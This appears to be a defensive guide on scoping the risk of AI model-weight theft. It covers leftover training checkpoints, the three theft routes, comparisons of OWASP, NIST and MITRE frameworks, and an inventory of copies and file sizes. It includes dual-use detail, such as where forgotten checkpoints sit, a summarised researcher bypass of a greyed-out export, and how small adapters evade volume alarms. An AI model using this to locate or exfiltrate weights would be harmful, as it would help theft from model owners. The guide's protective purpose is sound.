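# Model theft through exposed checkpoints, and how to scope the risk when models are hosted externally

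## Weights, checkpoints and the ways a model can be stolen

Model theft is the unauthorized copying of a trained AI model. The thief may copy the model's files, or may query the model through its normal interface and train an imitation on the answers. Either way, the owner still has the model and may not notice the theft.

When an organisation pays a cloud company to serve its model, the cloud company becomes largely responsible for preventing theft of the copy that answers users. But training produces many other copies, most of them older than the contract, and they tend to stay where the training software saved them. Organisations can easily overlook these copies and assume that theft is now the cloud company's problem. We need a few terms to distinguish the copies that a host protects from those it never received.

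### What there is to steal

A model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture that describes how to combine them, including how many layers there are, how wide they are and what order they come in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research institute RAND, describes the weights as the learnable parameters that hold an AI's core intelligence. Training sets the weights. The software shows the model examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this many thousands of times. A "model of 8 billion parameters" has 8 billion weights.

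Training a model is expensive, but its weights are easy to copy. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model without having the training data or paying for the training. The architecture is rarely an obstacle, because it is often public and the files that describe it are usually in the same folder as the weights.

A base model is the model from which further training starts. It is called open-weight if its maker lets anyone download the weights, and closed if the maker keeps them private. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples from a particular job. An insurer, for example, might use its claims files, paired with good summaries its staff wrote. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and produces a complete new model.

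A cheaper method leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. In a common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), training keeps a table of weights *W* fixed and learns a correction to it, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two long, thin tables. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. A correction of width 16 needs 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, which is less than one per cent of that. An adapter works only with the base model it corrects, but this gives the owner little protection if the base model is free to download.

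An externally hosted model runs on a supplier's systems, and its users send inputs and receive outputs over a network interface. The model may be the supplier's own, in which case the customer has never had the weights, or it may be one the customer made and uploaded, in which case the customer very likely still has them.

### Why training leaves copies behind

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's state at one point in training. The original reason for saving one is recovery, and *LayerCheck* (2026) defines checkpointing in those terms. Training can run for days or weeks on machines that fail, and *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes interruptions ranging from the crash of one processor to the outage of a whole cluster. After an interruption, a team loses only the work since its last checkpoint, or has to start again if it never saved one.

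Teams also save checkpoints so that they can choose the best version. A model that trains too long on a small set of examples starts to memorise them and does worse on new cases, so its final state is not always its best. Teams therefore test several checkpoints on examples the model has not seen and release the one with the best score. Every checkpoint saved before the released one is an intermediate checkpoint.

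Teams also keep checkpoints because they expect to train further when new data comes in. To resume exactly where training stopped, they need a full checkpoint, which contains the weights, the optimiser state (the running averages that steer each adjustment), the position in the training schedule and the state of the random-number generator. A thief who only wants to run the model needs only the weights. The reference page for Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a widely used training tool, describes an option that saves the weights alone. The resulting checkpoint is much smaller and can be used to run the model, but not to resume training.

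None of these reasons lasts long past the release, apart from the hope of further training. The files remain anyway, largely because the software keeps them by default. According to Hugging Face's *Trainer features*, the tool saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and keeps every one unless the user sets a limit. In version 5 of the library, the default is to save every 500 update steps with no limit, so a run of 10,000 steps leaves twenty checkpoints. The user can change the settings to keep only the single best checkpoint or the most recent few.

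The tool can also upload the model to Hugging Face's model-sharing site at each save, which puts copies outside the organisation. This setting is off by default. If an engineer turns it on and leaves the privacy setting blank, Hugging Face makes any new repository public, unless the organisation has set its default to private.

Large training systems store checkpoints in several places. Han and colleagues propose keeping small, frequent checkpoints in the training machines' memory and moving large, complete ones to remote storage in the background. The checkpoints in memory are lost when the machines shut down, but a complete copy in remote storage can remain for years after the run, by which time the person who started the job may have changed teams.

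The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its summary of RAND's catalogue of attacks on weights, lists unmonitored extra copies alongside misconfigured access as ways to bypass the main security system. That seems right, because an organisation may guard its production model very well and still lose it through a copy left in a folder of old training runs.

### Three routes to a copy

The OWASP AI Exchange is a free, collectively written guide to AI security that feeds into international standards. It is a project of the software-security organisation OWASP. The central threat table in its *AI Security Overview* lists three ways a model can lose its confidentiality, sorted by where the attack happens: in the engineering environment, in the deployed model through a break-in, or through ordinary use of the model. This split is useful because a different party may be in charge of each place.

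To steal a model directly from development storage, a thief needs access to wherever the team keeps its training output. That may be a bucket (a named container for files in cloud storage, with its own access rules), a shared drive, a model repository or an engineer's laptop. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* lists insiders, compromised repositories and weak storage controls as the usual ways in. It also warns that outside software components run in the same environment, some of them doing the training itself, so a malicious library could reach the weights without anyone logging in. The thief gets an exact copy of the model, often in several versions, and can continue training it if he has a full checkpoint. This storage is controlled by the organisation that trained the model or by the contractor that trained it on the organisation's behalf.

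Direct theft from the running system means breaking into production. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* lists the targets as executables, memory, and any other point where the live system stores or transfers the weights. This also yields an exact copy, though normally only of the version in service. The Exchange puts side-channel attacks in the same category. In these, the attacker measures response times, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions while the model runs, and infers details of its structure or some of its weights, but far less than the whole model. When a model is hosted externally, the supplier controls the servers, and the customer can do little beyond guarding its own login and asking the supplier questions.

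Model extraction doesn't require a break-in. The thief sends the model many inputs, collects the outputs and trains a new model on the pairs. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* adds that the thief can also harvest the pairs from logs or intercept them in transit, in which case the model never receives an unusual query. The Exchange calls this "model exfiltration" and gives "model extraction" as a synonym, but the first term is confusing because exfiltration usually means carrying files out. The result is an imitation whose quality depends on the model and on how much the interface reveals. Control lies with whoever decides who may query the model, how often, and how much detail it returns. For a hosted model behind a customer's own application, the customer and the supplier share that control.

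A stolen copy of a model can save a competitor the cost of developing it, or let an attacker practise on their own machine with no access control, monitoring or limit on the number of attempts. For example, someone with a copy of a model that flags suspicious insurance claims can reword a false claim until the copy passes it, and only then submit it to the insurer. The owner's logs would show a single unremarkable claim. Crafting an input so that a model classifies it wrongly is called an evasion attack.

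An imitation of the model may be good enough for evasion, which the OWASP AI Exchange considers the main attack that an extracted model supports. It thinks most other attacks need a more detailed copy than extraction can usually provide. Stolen files don't have this limitation, which is a reason for an organisation with stored copies of its model to look at those before worrying about extraction through queries.

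### What moves when a supplier takes over

Suppose a team fine-tunes an open-weight model for 10,000 steps on the default settings. Its storage bucket now holds twenty checkpoints. The team tests them, uploads the best one, number seventeen, to a hosting company, and connects its application to the host's interface.

When a team has its model hosted externally, an intruder who wants to steal it from the running system has to break into the host's servers instead of the team's. The host may well be better at keeping intruders out.

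After the upload, the bucket still holds twenty checkpoints, and number seventeen has the same weights as the model in production. The host's guards, certificates and encryption don't protect the bucket, so a thief with read access to it can copy those weights without going near the host. Extraction also remains possible, because anyone who can collect the application's outputs can train a model on them. The host's own interface is a second source of outputs, available to anyone who holds the team's access key. The upload also means that complete copies of the production model are now in at least two places instead of one.

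The software does not delete checkpoints by default after the upload, and a team may have good reasons to keep them, such as wanting to change hosts, go back to an earlier version or train further next year. Some teams surely do delete them, and for those teams the move to a supplier removes most of the development-storage problem. If we know only that the model runs at a supplier, we know who guards the production servers but not whether anyone guards the development bucket.

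### An insurer with four components

Few organisations obtain and run all their AI in the same way. The OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes using a hosted model, running a model that someone else made, and training or adapting one, and notes that real systems often combine all three. It advises recording responsibilities for each component rather than classifying the whole product as one type. From here on, an invented insurer with four components, lettered A to D, illustrates why this matters.

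| Component | Model | Who trains it | Where it runs | Weights that the insurer has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: staff assistant | Closed; the insurer writes prompts only | The supplier | The supplier's systems | None |
| B: claims summariser | Open-weight base model, 8 billion parameters | The insurer fine-tunes it | An outside host | The fine-tuned model and its checkpoints |
| C: fraud classifier | The insurer's own | The insurer | The insurer's own servers | All of them |
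| D: tuned closed model | Closed; fine-tuned inside the supplier's service | The supplier's service, on the insurer's examples | The supplier's systems | None |

An inventory that recorded only how each model is hosted would put A, B and D in one group and C in another. That grouping works for theft from the running system but not for theft from development storage, where B belongs with C.

With A, the insurer sends prompts to someone else's model, so it has no weights to lose. Those prompts may be confidential, but stealing them is not model theft.

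B is in the same position as the team with the twenty checkpoints. The insurer trained an open-weight base model on its own claims and gave the fine-tuned model to a host. Anyone can download the base model, so only what the fine-tuning added is worth stealing, and the insurer's own storage holds many checkpoints that contain it.

C involves no supplier, and all three routes lead to systems that the insurer runs. A competitor might want the classifier, but a fraud ring could use it directly for the rehearsals described above, which makes C the component with the most obvious thief.

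D is harder to classify. The OWASP AI Exchange places fine-tuning a hosted model between using a model and training one, because the two parties share the responsibilities. The insurer supplied the examples and paid for the training, but it has never held the resulting weights. A thief would have to get them from the supplier, or imitate the model through its interface. The insurer does hold the file of training examples. Losing that file would be a data leak, not model theft, although a thief could fine-tune another base model on it and perhaps get something similar.

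## Deciding whether model theft is a risk for your organisation

No organisation can defend every AI component against every known attack, so each has to decide which threats to leave out. Whether to leave out model theft should depend mostly on whether the organisation has ever changed a model's weights and whether a stolen copy would harm the organisation. Where the model runs matters much less to this decision, though it affects who has to protect the model.

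### The OWASP AI Exchange's questions

The OWASP AI Exchange publishes a decision tree for identifying the threats that matter to a particular system. Its questions are grouped by kind of harm, such as a misbehaving model, leaked training data or a stolen model. Answering them produces a list of attacks that are possible in theory. The team then works out how each attack could happen in its own case and what damage it would do, and drops the ones that don't matter.

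As of 2026, the group on theft has only one question: do you train or fine-tune the model yourself, and is it either intellectual property or open to an evasion attack? If so, your team should consider theft from development storage, theft from the running system, and extraction through queries. Otherwise, it can leave theft out.

To check whether a model is open to evasion, the team returns to the earlier question of whether it classifies things, as spam filters and fraud detectors do. The Exchange also suggests considering who would gain from a wrong answer. A spammer gains from a spam filter's mistakes, while a patient who sends in a photograph of a rash usually wants the right diagnosis. The Exchange does give an example of a patient who would gain from a wrong diagnosis, by faking a skin disease to claim compensation from a restaurant.

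The theft question doesn't refer to hosting. The tree does include the question "Who runs the model?", but in the group on misbehaviour, where it determines who has to stop attackers from tampering with the deployed model. If a supplier runs the model, the customer should choose a trustworthy one.

The tree is a summary, and the fuller entries use a wider test. In *Development-time threats*, the OWASP AI Exchange counts theft as a threat if the model is a trade secret or any attack through its input is a risk, unless the model is already public. It uses the same test for theft from the running system. Attacks through the input include evasion, attempts to extract training data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions into the text that the model reads.

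The difference matters for component B, the insurer's claims summariser. Someone with a copy of B could test hidden sentences in a claim letter until the summary leaves out an awkward fact, or could prompt the copy for details of old claims. The wider test keeps B on the list, so it seems the better one. Under the tree, B could drop off, because it doesn't classify anything and so isn't open to evasion in the tree's sense, and the team might well decide that a summariser isn't valuable intellectual property. The exception for public models doesn't remove B, because only its base model is public.

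The three delivery models from the previous section help to show who is responsible for what:

- An organisation that uses a hosted model leaves the model and its servers to the supplier, but still has to secure its own application, prompts, logins and monitoring.
- An organisation that runs someone else's model also has to check that the files are genuine and protect the servers.
- An organisation that trains or adapts a model is responsible, on top of this, for the training data, the training process and what the Exchange calls the "resulting model artifacts".

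Checkpoints are model artifacts. They are therefore the responsibility of whoever did the training, even if the finished model later moves to a host.

The customer and the provider share security responsibilities for a fine-tuned hosted model such as component D. The Exchange doesn't specify how to divide them, but tells the customer to agree on this with the provider, for example in a responsibility matrix, a table of security tasks and who does each one. If the provider won't explain how it handles a risk, the customer can accept the risk, add its own protections or use another provider.

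The Exchange recommends recording responsibilities for each component, listing the artifacts within it, and giving every artifact an owner or supplier. For B, that means separate entries for the base model, the file of training claims, the checkpoints and the uploaded copy. The host looks after only the uploaded copy, while the insurer has the training claims and the checkpoints.

### "The model is hosted externally, so theft does not apply"

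Many teams would like to rule out model theft because their model is hosted externally, and there is a good case for doing so. The Exchange observes that organisations don't often fine-tune generative models, because of the cost and complexity. If most customers of hosted models have never trained one, this quick test usually gives the right answer.

Checking whether model theft is a risk also avoids unnecessary work. Many AI security controls are expensive, and an unsigned remark in the Exchange's threat-modelling advice describes many cases of protections against threats that "effectively don't matter". If a team doesn't have the model files, it could spend the money set aside for encrypting, monitoring and reviewing them on protecting its prompts or its customers' data.

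The Exchange says, in discussing input data, that a vendor may protect its environment better than the customer can protect its own. This probably holds for weight files too, at least for a small customer and a large host. The Exchange also gives using well-secured cloud services for training, hosting and storage as an example of transferring a risk to a third party. Hosts do have breaches, including one at Fireworks AI covered in a later section, but an occasional breach doesn't show that customers would have done better.

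This reasoning holds if the supplier has the only copies of the weights, as it does for component A, the staff assistant. The insurer has no weights of its own there, so "not applicable" is the right entry. External hosting isn't really the reason, though. If the insurer ran an unmodified open-weight model on its own servers, it would still have nothing worth stealing, since anyone could download the same files.

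For D, the shortcut is right about the insurer's own storage, but not about the supplier's systems or the interface. "Not applicable" suggests that nobody needs to act. Under the Exchange's rule, a customer who can't implement a control should require it of the supplier and check the evidence. So the entry for D should record that the supplier has to prevent direct theft, and that someone at the insurer has to ask how it does so.

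The shortcut fails for B because the insurer's own storage still holds the checkpoints. The host does not control that storage and may not know it exists. Marking model theft "not applicable" in the risk register also leaves nobody responsible for reviewing who can read the files.

A team can easily make this mistake even while following good advice. The Exchange's checklist for externally hosted models covers where the model runs, how long the vendor keeps data, what it logs and whether it trains on the customer's input. These questions suit the ready-made models the checklist is meant for. A team that used the checklist for B would get useful answers about its claims data but none about its weights.

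A better shortcut is "we have never changed any weights, so theft does not apply". It is just as short and gives the right answer for all four components. It also saves nearly as much work, because every organisation that can safely ignore theft for a hosted model can still do so.

### What other frameworks cover

The other main standard frameworks probably wouldn't catch the error, partly because they were written for other purposes.

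OWASP's GenAI Security Project, a sister project of the Exchange, publishes a top-ten list of risks for applications built on language models. Model theft had its own entry until the 2025 edition dropped it, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. OWASP (2026) announced the latest edition in September. Its ten categories, listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, include supply chain risks, poisoning and sensitive information disclosure, but still not model theft.

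OWASP still covers parts of model theft under other headings. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* includes copying a model by training another on its outputs, and collecting weights through side channels. A software vendor's glossary, CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, still places model extraction under that heading in the 2026 edition, and mentions leaked "fine-tuning artifacts" under Hidden Context Exposure. That phrase could mean adapters or training files, and the harm the glossary describes is that attackers learn about the system, which is different from losing the model.

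The list covers extraction, which concerns anyone whose application exposes a model, but it has no category for developers whose checkpoints are copied out of storage. That omission is defensible in a list about applications, and the OWASP AI Exchange describes the list as intentionally incomplete and meant for quick awareness. But according to Real Python, security teams use it as a coverage checklist. A team that did so for B could complete all ten items without considering the storage bucket.

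Theft's absence from OWASP's 2026 ranking doesn't necessarily mean that theft is rare. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that the 2026 edition is the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of real incident data. This makes the ranking more credible, but the data probably covers theft poorly, because owners can't report a theft they never noticed.

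NIST, the American standards agency, is writing a series of overlays, which are sets of controls selected from its general security catalogue, with guidance added for AI. The project's current page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project's name included "Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. The latest overlay text on the page is still a discussion draft from January 2026, although NIST had planned to issue a fuller draft for public comment by the end of June.

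NIST's January draft (2026) covers using and fine-tuning predictive AI, on the organisation's own premises or at a third party. Predictive AI includes classifiers like the insurer's component C. The draft applies its control against exfiltration to deployment and maintenance but not to training, because NIST assumes that exfiltration may have less impact during development and training, where ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it.

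The frameworks disagree most clearly on this point. The OWASP AI Exchange treats theft from development as a threat in its own right, and notes that sensitive data is typically in the development environment in AI, but in production in ordinary software. NIST's assumption makes sense for information that leaks through the application's answers, because a model in training doesn't yet have users. It makes little sense for a finished checkpoint, because the weights are worth as much to a thief who takes them from a storage bucket as to one who takes them from the host's servers.

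NIST's draft does include protections for development storage. It applies least privilege (giving each person and program only the access it needs) at every stage, and suggests limiting automated accounts to specific model artifacts. It also proposes controls for stored information and publicly accessible content, and assumes that the organisation already has a standard set of protections. An insurer that did all this would probably have closed the bucket, but it might still not know that the bucket contained a model, and so might not treat a leak as the loss of a model.

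NIST plans separate volumes for users and developers, but it groups people who fine-tune models with the users. B would therefore come under the planned volume on adapting and using generative AI. C, which the insurer trains itself, could come under both the predictive volume and the one for developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says the developers' overlay could match existing controls to the model artifacts that NIST has identified as critical for security, so that overlay seems the right place to cover checkpoints. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

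MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It is organised around the attacker, so it helps more with working out how a theft might happen than with deciding whether an organisation has anything to steal. The OWASP AI Exchange refers to ATLAS when it covers poisoned data and compromised supply chains, but not in its entry on stolen development models.

The Exchange is the best starting point because it is the only one of these frameworks with a direct test for whether theft applies. But answering its single question won't tell you where the copies are or who is responsible for them.

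### Five questions to ask about each component

A team should go through the following list separately for each component. The first question is the Exchange's question about training, and the last is a wider version of the Exchange's question about harm. The questions in between are about where the files are.

1. Have we ever changed any weights? Training from scratch, full fine-tuning and training an adapter all count, but writing prompts or giving the model documents to consult doesn't.
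   - If not, record "no weights changed" and stop. There is one exception, which the Exchange's tree doesn't cover: a supplier may have given us its closed model to run on our own servers. We then hold weights that the supplier would very much like to keep private, and should continue with the list and read the contract.
   - If so, someone could imitate the model through its interface wherever it runs. Continue, to find out who could copy the files.

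2. Can we or the host export the weights?
   - If we can, assume that somebody already has. Theft from our own storage is in scope until a search shows that there are no copies.
   - If only the host can, direct theft can happen only at the host, and we need to ask how it prevents this.
   - If nobody knows, treat the answer as yes until the host replies in writing. A promise of a "private instance" doesn't settle it, because the Exchange warns that this may describe the interface and not the model.

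3. Where did training run?
   - If it ran on our own machines or in our own account with a cloud company, the storage is ours to check. Renting the machines doesn't make the cloud company responsible for whom we let in.
   - If a contractor did the training, ask what it kept afterwards.
   - If it ran in a supplier's fine-tuning service, the supplier may have checkpoints as well as the final model.
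   - Several of these may be true at once, for instance if an engineer did the early trials on a laptop.

4. Who has received copies? Hosts and contractors are the obvious recipients. The OWASP AI Exchange also mentions model conversion services, which change a model from one file format to another and need the weights to do so.
   - Each recipient is another place where theft can happen, and needs someone on our side to follow it up.
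   - If there are no recipients, the places we have already found make up the whole list.
   - If a copy has reached a public site, there may be nothing left to steal. We should treat that as an incident and find out who has downloaded it.

5. Would a copy harm us through lost advantage, evasion or leaked training data?
   - If any of these is a yes, theft is a risk for this component. The next step is to rate its likelihood and impact.
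   - If all three are a no, record theft as possible but accepted, with the reason and the date.

A model can reproduce pieces of its training data, and a thief with a copy can keep prompting it for as long as they like. The Exchange considers model inversion, which reconstructs training examples, and membership inference, which tests whether a particular person's record was among them, to be "low to zero risks" for generative models. But it treats sensitive data in ordinary output as a separate problem, which generative models make more likely. A team can safely rule out exposure of sensitive training data if the data was harmless, but not just because the model is a language model.

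If a model has few copies and its training data isn't sensitive, you can start by asking whether theft would cause harm, and skip the rest of the assessment if the answer is no. Otherwise, starting with that question can mislead you, because people tend to answer for the production model they know. The model's files may also include an early version that the team trained before removing customers' names from the data.

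### The insurer's answers

The table shows the insurer's answers for each component. Component A needs only the first question, so its column has dashes for the other four.

| | A: staff assistant | B: claims summariser | C: fraud classifier | D: tuned closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights changed? | No | Yes, by fine-tuning | Yes, all of them | Yes, by the supplier's service on the insurer's examples |
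| Who can export them? | – | The insurer, and possibly the host | The insurer | Not the insurer; the supplier has to confirm who can |
| Where did training run? | – | The insurer's systems | The insurer's systems | The supplier's systems |
| Who has received copies? | – | The host | Nobody, as far as the insurer knows | Nobody outside the supplier, if the supplier confirms this |
| Would a copy do harm? | – | Yes: it may reveal claims data and lets attackers practise prompt injection | Yes: fraud rings could practise evasion | Probably: it may reveal the examples or give away an advantage |
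| Is theft in scope? | No | Yes, by all three routes | Yes, by all three routes | Yes, at the supplier and through the interface |
| Who has to act? | Nobody | The insurer for its storage, the host for its servers, both for the interface | The insurer | The supplier for the files, both for the interface; the insurer checks |

B and D look alike from outside, and the main difference is that the insurer has B's files. If D's supplier started offering downloads of tuned models and an engineer downloaded D, it would need the same treatment as B from then on. The insurer should therefore answer the questions again when a supplier changes its service, even if the model stays the same.

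The answers about recipients are the least reliable in the table. "Nobody, as far as the insurer knows" could mean that someone checked the records or that nobody in the meeting remembered sending a copy, so the insurer should note which.

### Two ways to get the wrong answer

Suppose the insurer combines A, B and C in a single claims product. Staff ask the assistant questions, read the summaries and see a fraud score beside each claim. The risk register has one row for the product, marked "hosted" and "model theft: not applicable" because the assistant was the first component anyone discussed. That row is right for A. It is wrong for B, because hosting a model externally doesn't rule out theft, and wrong for C, which isn't hosted externally.

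The insurer may discover the mistake when an engineer wants to retrain the fraud classifier and asks for its weights, which the register implies the insurer doesn't have. A lawyer may also notice that the host's contract refers to a model uploaded by the customer. Someone can find the mistake sooner by asking who uploaded the model in each row marked "hosted". If a colleague did, the organisation had a copy that day and probably still does. The organisation can correct the register by splitting the row into components and listing the artifacts under each.

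The other mistake is harder to spot, because every entry in the register can be correct. Suppose the insurer spent two months fine-tuning an open-weight model on internal emails and helpdesk tickets. The answers were poor, so it cancelled the pilot and signed a contract for A, a closed model. The register lists only systems in use, so it omits the pilot, and the team can truthfully say that it hasn't changed any of A's weights.

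The pilot's checkpoints may still be in storage. No competitor would want them, and the model makes no decisions that anyone would want to evade. But it was trained on staff emails, so the insurer should answer yes to the question about leaked training data. The access rules may also be loose if the people who set them expected to delete everything within weeks.

If the insurer doesn't look for forgotten pilots, an outsider may find their files first. Reviews of cloud costs often uncover these pilots through a monthly storage charge that nobody can explain, or an old invoice for rented graphics processors. The team can also compare the register with the cloud account's history of training jobs, if it has one.

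Better records would help with future pilots. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends keeping an AI bill of materials (a structured list of a system's models, data and software) and preserving it after the system is retired. It also points to a British government code of practice that includes a principle on disposing of data and models properly. Neither helps to find a pilot that ended before anyone opened a record for it, so invoices and job histories are the better place to look for past projects.

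## Listing every copy of the model and what each is worth to a thief

The insurer has decided that theft is a risk for components B, C and D, so it needs a list of the files a thief could take. The best way to make one is to follow each training run from the first trial to the finished model and note every place where a person or program saved weights. If the insurer relies on what people remember, it will probably hear about little beyond the production model and the main training bucket.

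Even an organisation with a mature security system may not have a list of its model copies. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, doesn't explicitly cover the development environment. The Exchange recommends adding model parameters and training data to any existing asset list for that environment.

### Where a training run leaves weights

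For B, the first copies were probably made before the main run. An engineer tries the training code on a small sample, often in a notebook (a document that combines code with its results), and saves the resulting model to see whether it is any good.

The main run writes to the disks of the training machines, and from there to cloud storage. SageMaker, a service that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells for training and running models, can do this in three ways, according to AWS's *SageMaker AI environment variables and the default paths for training storage locations*. It copies the checkpoint folder to cloud storage during training. When the job ends, it compresses and copies the final model and a separate folder for other outputs, which AWS says might include weights. An engineer who checks only the final model's folder could therefore miss two other sets of weights.

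The originals may still be on the training machine. On machines with fast built-in disks, SageMaker uses those disks for checkpoints and finished models, according to AWS's *Managing storage paths for different types of instance local storage*. Files on a rented machine's built-in disk are normally lost when the rental ends, but a company's own server keeps them until someone deletes them.

A file can also contain more copies of the model than its name suggests. A note on a code change from about four years ago, shown in SemanticDiff's *output management checkpoints and final model*, describes a Hugging Face example that should have produced a model of about 500 MB. The output file, "model.tar.gz", was 12 GB because the software had packed every checkpoint into it. A colleague who asked for the model would have received all the checkpoints as well.

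After training, people and programs make further copies:

| Place | How the weights get there | Why a search may miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook or laptop | An engineer opens a checkpoint to look at its answers | The disk isn't among the cloud account's buckets |
| Experiment tracker (software that records the settings and scores of each run) | The engineer lets it save the model along with the scores | It may be an outside service with its own logins |
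| Model registry (a catalogue of model versions) | The team registers a candidate for release | Old versions stay when a new one replaces them |
| Container image (a package with a program and everything it needs to run) | Someone builds the weights into the package | A search by file name doesn't look inside images |
| Backup | A scheduled job copies a whole disk or bucket | It survives when someone deletes the original |
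| Staging area for upload | An engineer leaves the file where the host can fetch it | Everyone expected it to be there for an afternoon |
| Tester's or partner's system | Someone sends a copy for evaluation | The organisation can't search it |

A company that builds its model into a container image for every release will have a series of old versions in its image store. *ModeLeak*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a similar buildup in a test the company's researchers ran in their own project on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. Each time they deployed a model, the platform put the model's image in a new repository. The researchers found a way to download the images of every model deployed in the project. Google has since fixed the flaws they used.

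A fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, helps the team recognise renamed copies because identical files have the same fingerprint. The Exchange recommends recording the fingerprints of approved weights to detect tampering, and the team can use the same record to discover that a file called "test_old" is really the production model. Fingerprints don't match if someone has converted the model to another format or split it into files differently, so the team should also search by file type and size.

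### What fine-tuning services put in the customer's storage

Many teams send their training examples to a supplier's fine-tuning service instead of running the training themselves. Whether they get a copy of the weights depends on the service, and sometimes on which model they choose.

| Service | What the customer's own storage receives | Where the tuned model is |
|---|---|---|
| Google, open-weight models | The final model and intermediate checkpoints | The customer's storage |
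| Google, Gemini models | Evaluation results, if the customer asks for them | Google's platform |
| Amazon Bedrock | Scores from training; with distillation, also sample prompts | Storage managed by AWS |
| Amazon SageMaker, the customer's own training code | Checkpoints, the final model and other outputs | The customer's storage |
| Amazon SageMaker, Nova models | No weights, according to AWS's description of where they go | A bucket owned by Amazon |
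| OpenAI | No weights that its guide mentions | OpenAI's platform |
| Microsoft Foundry, serverless | No weights; the customer can't download the model | Microsoft's systems |

Google's two rows show why listing copies by supplier name alone isn't enough. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, as of October 2026, a team that tunes a model such as Llama 3.1 gets the weight files in a storage folder it chooses, and can export the model to run elsewhere. Google stores up to ten checkpoints, with one for each epoch (one pass through the training examples) if the run has fewer than ten. The numbers in the folder names can skip, so a jump from checkpoint 5 to checkpoint 10 doesn't mean that someone removed the ones in between.

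Gemini is Google's closed model, and Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning* describes no weight files in the customer's storage that a thief could take. Google saves about one checkpoint per epoch, up to around ten, and gives each its own endpoint, a network address at which it answers queries. The customer may therefore have around ten versions of its model running. Copying the tuned model within the platform also copies all its checkpoints. A setting, off by default, keeps only the last checkpoint.

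Amazon's services also differ. Bedrock, its service for using ready-made models, puts a folder named after the tuning job in the customer's bucket, but this contains only tables of scores, according to AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job*. If the customer used distillation, there will also be sample prompts and a report on which prompts the service accepted. These may be confidential, but no one can run them as a model.

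On SageMaker, a team that trains an open-weight model with its own code gets the weights. If it tunes Nova, Amazon's closed model family, the output goes to a bucket that Amazon owns, according to AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI*. AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* says that Nova checkpoints from HyperPod, the SageMaker option for large training clusters, also go to a bucket managed by the service, from which the customer can evaluate them or run them in Bedrock. Customers have to contact AWS support to delete old files, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization FAQs*, so deletion may take longer than the team expects.

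OpenAI creates a full checkpoint after every fine-tuning epoch and keeps the last three, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. Customers can query each one by its ID. OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users, but existing users can still create training jobs for some months. Their tuned models will remain available until OpenAI retires the base models, so those retirement dates are the latest end dates for the tuned models' entries in an inventory.

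Microsoft is the only one of these suppliers that explicitly rules out downloads. *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* says this of models tuned and run through the serverless option, where Microsoft manages the machines, in the older version of its Foundry platform. The customer can delete such a model at any time. If the customer chooses "managed compute", the weights go to dedicated virtual machines that the customer must manage, so those machines belong on the customer's list of copies.

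For another group of models, including OpenAI's, Microsoft promises that only the customer can use the tuned model and that the customer can delete it, but doesn't say whether it can be downloaded. Microsoft also warns that it may copy the training data and the resulting weights to another region when a customer tunes one of these models with the cheaper Global Training option.

The guides for Gemini, Bedrock and OpenAI also don't cover whether customers can download the models. It is reasonable to assume they can't, but an insurer relying on that assumption for component D should get the supplier to confirm it in writing.

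Someone else may be able to copy a model even when the customer cannot export it. In the Vertex AI test, Google's console had greyed out the export button for a tuned language model, but Palo Alto Networks found the model's adapter in a storage bucket on Google's side and copied it. The insurer should therefore list D in the inventory, even though it has none of D's files.

### How large the files are

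A larger file takes longer to steal, and someone is more likely to notice the traffic. B has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each.

A full checkpoint is seven times as large as the weights alone. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two four-byte running averages for each weight. Training software often also keeps a more precise four-byte copy of the weight, so that tiny adjustments aren't lost to rounding. With the two-byte weight itself, that makes 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per weight. For 8 billion weights that is 112 GB, and B's twenty checkpoints take up 2.24 TB.

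An adapter is tiny in comparison. Correcting one table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at width 16 takes 131,072 extra weights. An adapter that corrects four such tables in each of 32 layers has 131,072 × 4 × 32 weights, or about 16.8 million, which take up 34 MB at two bytes each.

The table shows how long each download would take over an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second. The third row is for a version compressed to four bits per weight, which an engineer might make to run the model on a laptop.

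| File | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 34 MB | 3 seconds |
| Release weights | 16 GB | 21 minutes |
| Release weights, compressed to 4 bits | 4 GB | 5 minutes |
| One full checkpoint | 112 GB | 2.5 hours |
| Twenty full checkpoints | 2.24 TB | 50 hours |

RAND (2024) expects the size of the most advanced models to help their owners, because unauthorised copying of terabytes is easier to monitor or prevent. B's owner benefits much less. An alarm set for terabyte transfers would miss the release weights, and few alarms based on volume would catch the adapter. A thief also doesn't need to take all 2.24 TB. Training software often saves the weights and the optimiser state in separate files, in which case 16 GB from one folder is enough.

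A search for files over 1 GB will find B's checkpoints unless the software has split them into smaller pieces, but it will not find adapters. The team has to look for those by file name or by checking what each training job produced.

### What each file gives a thief

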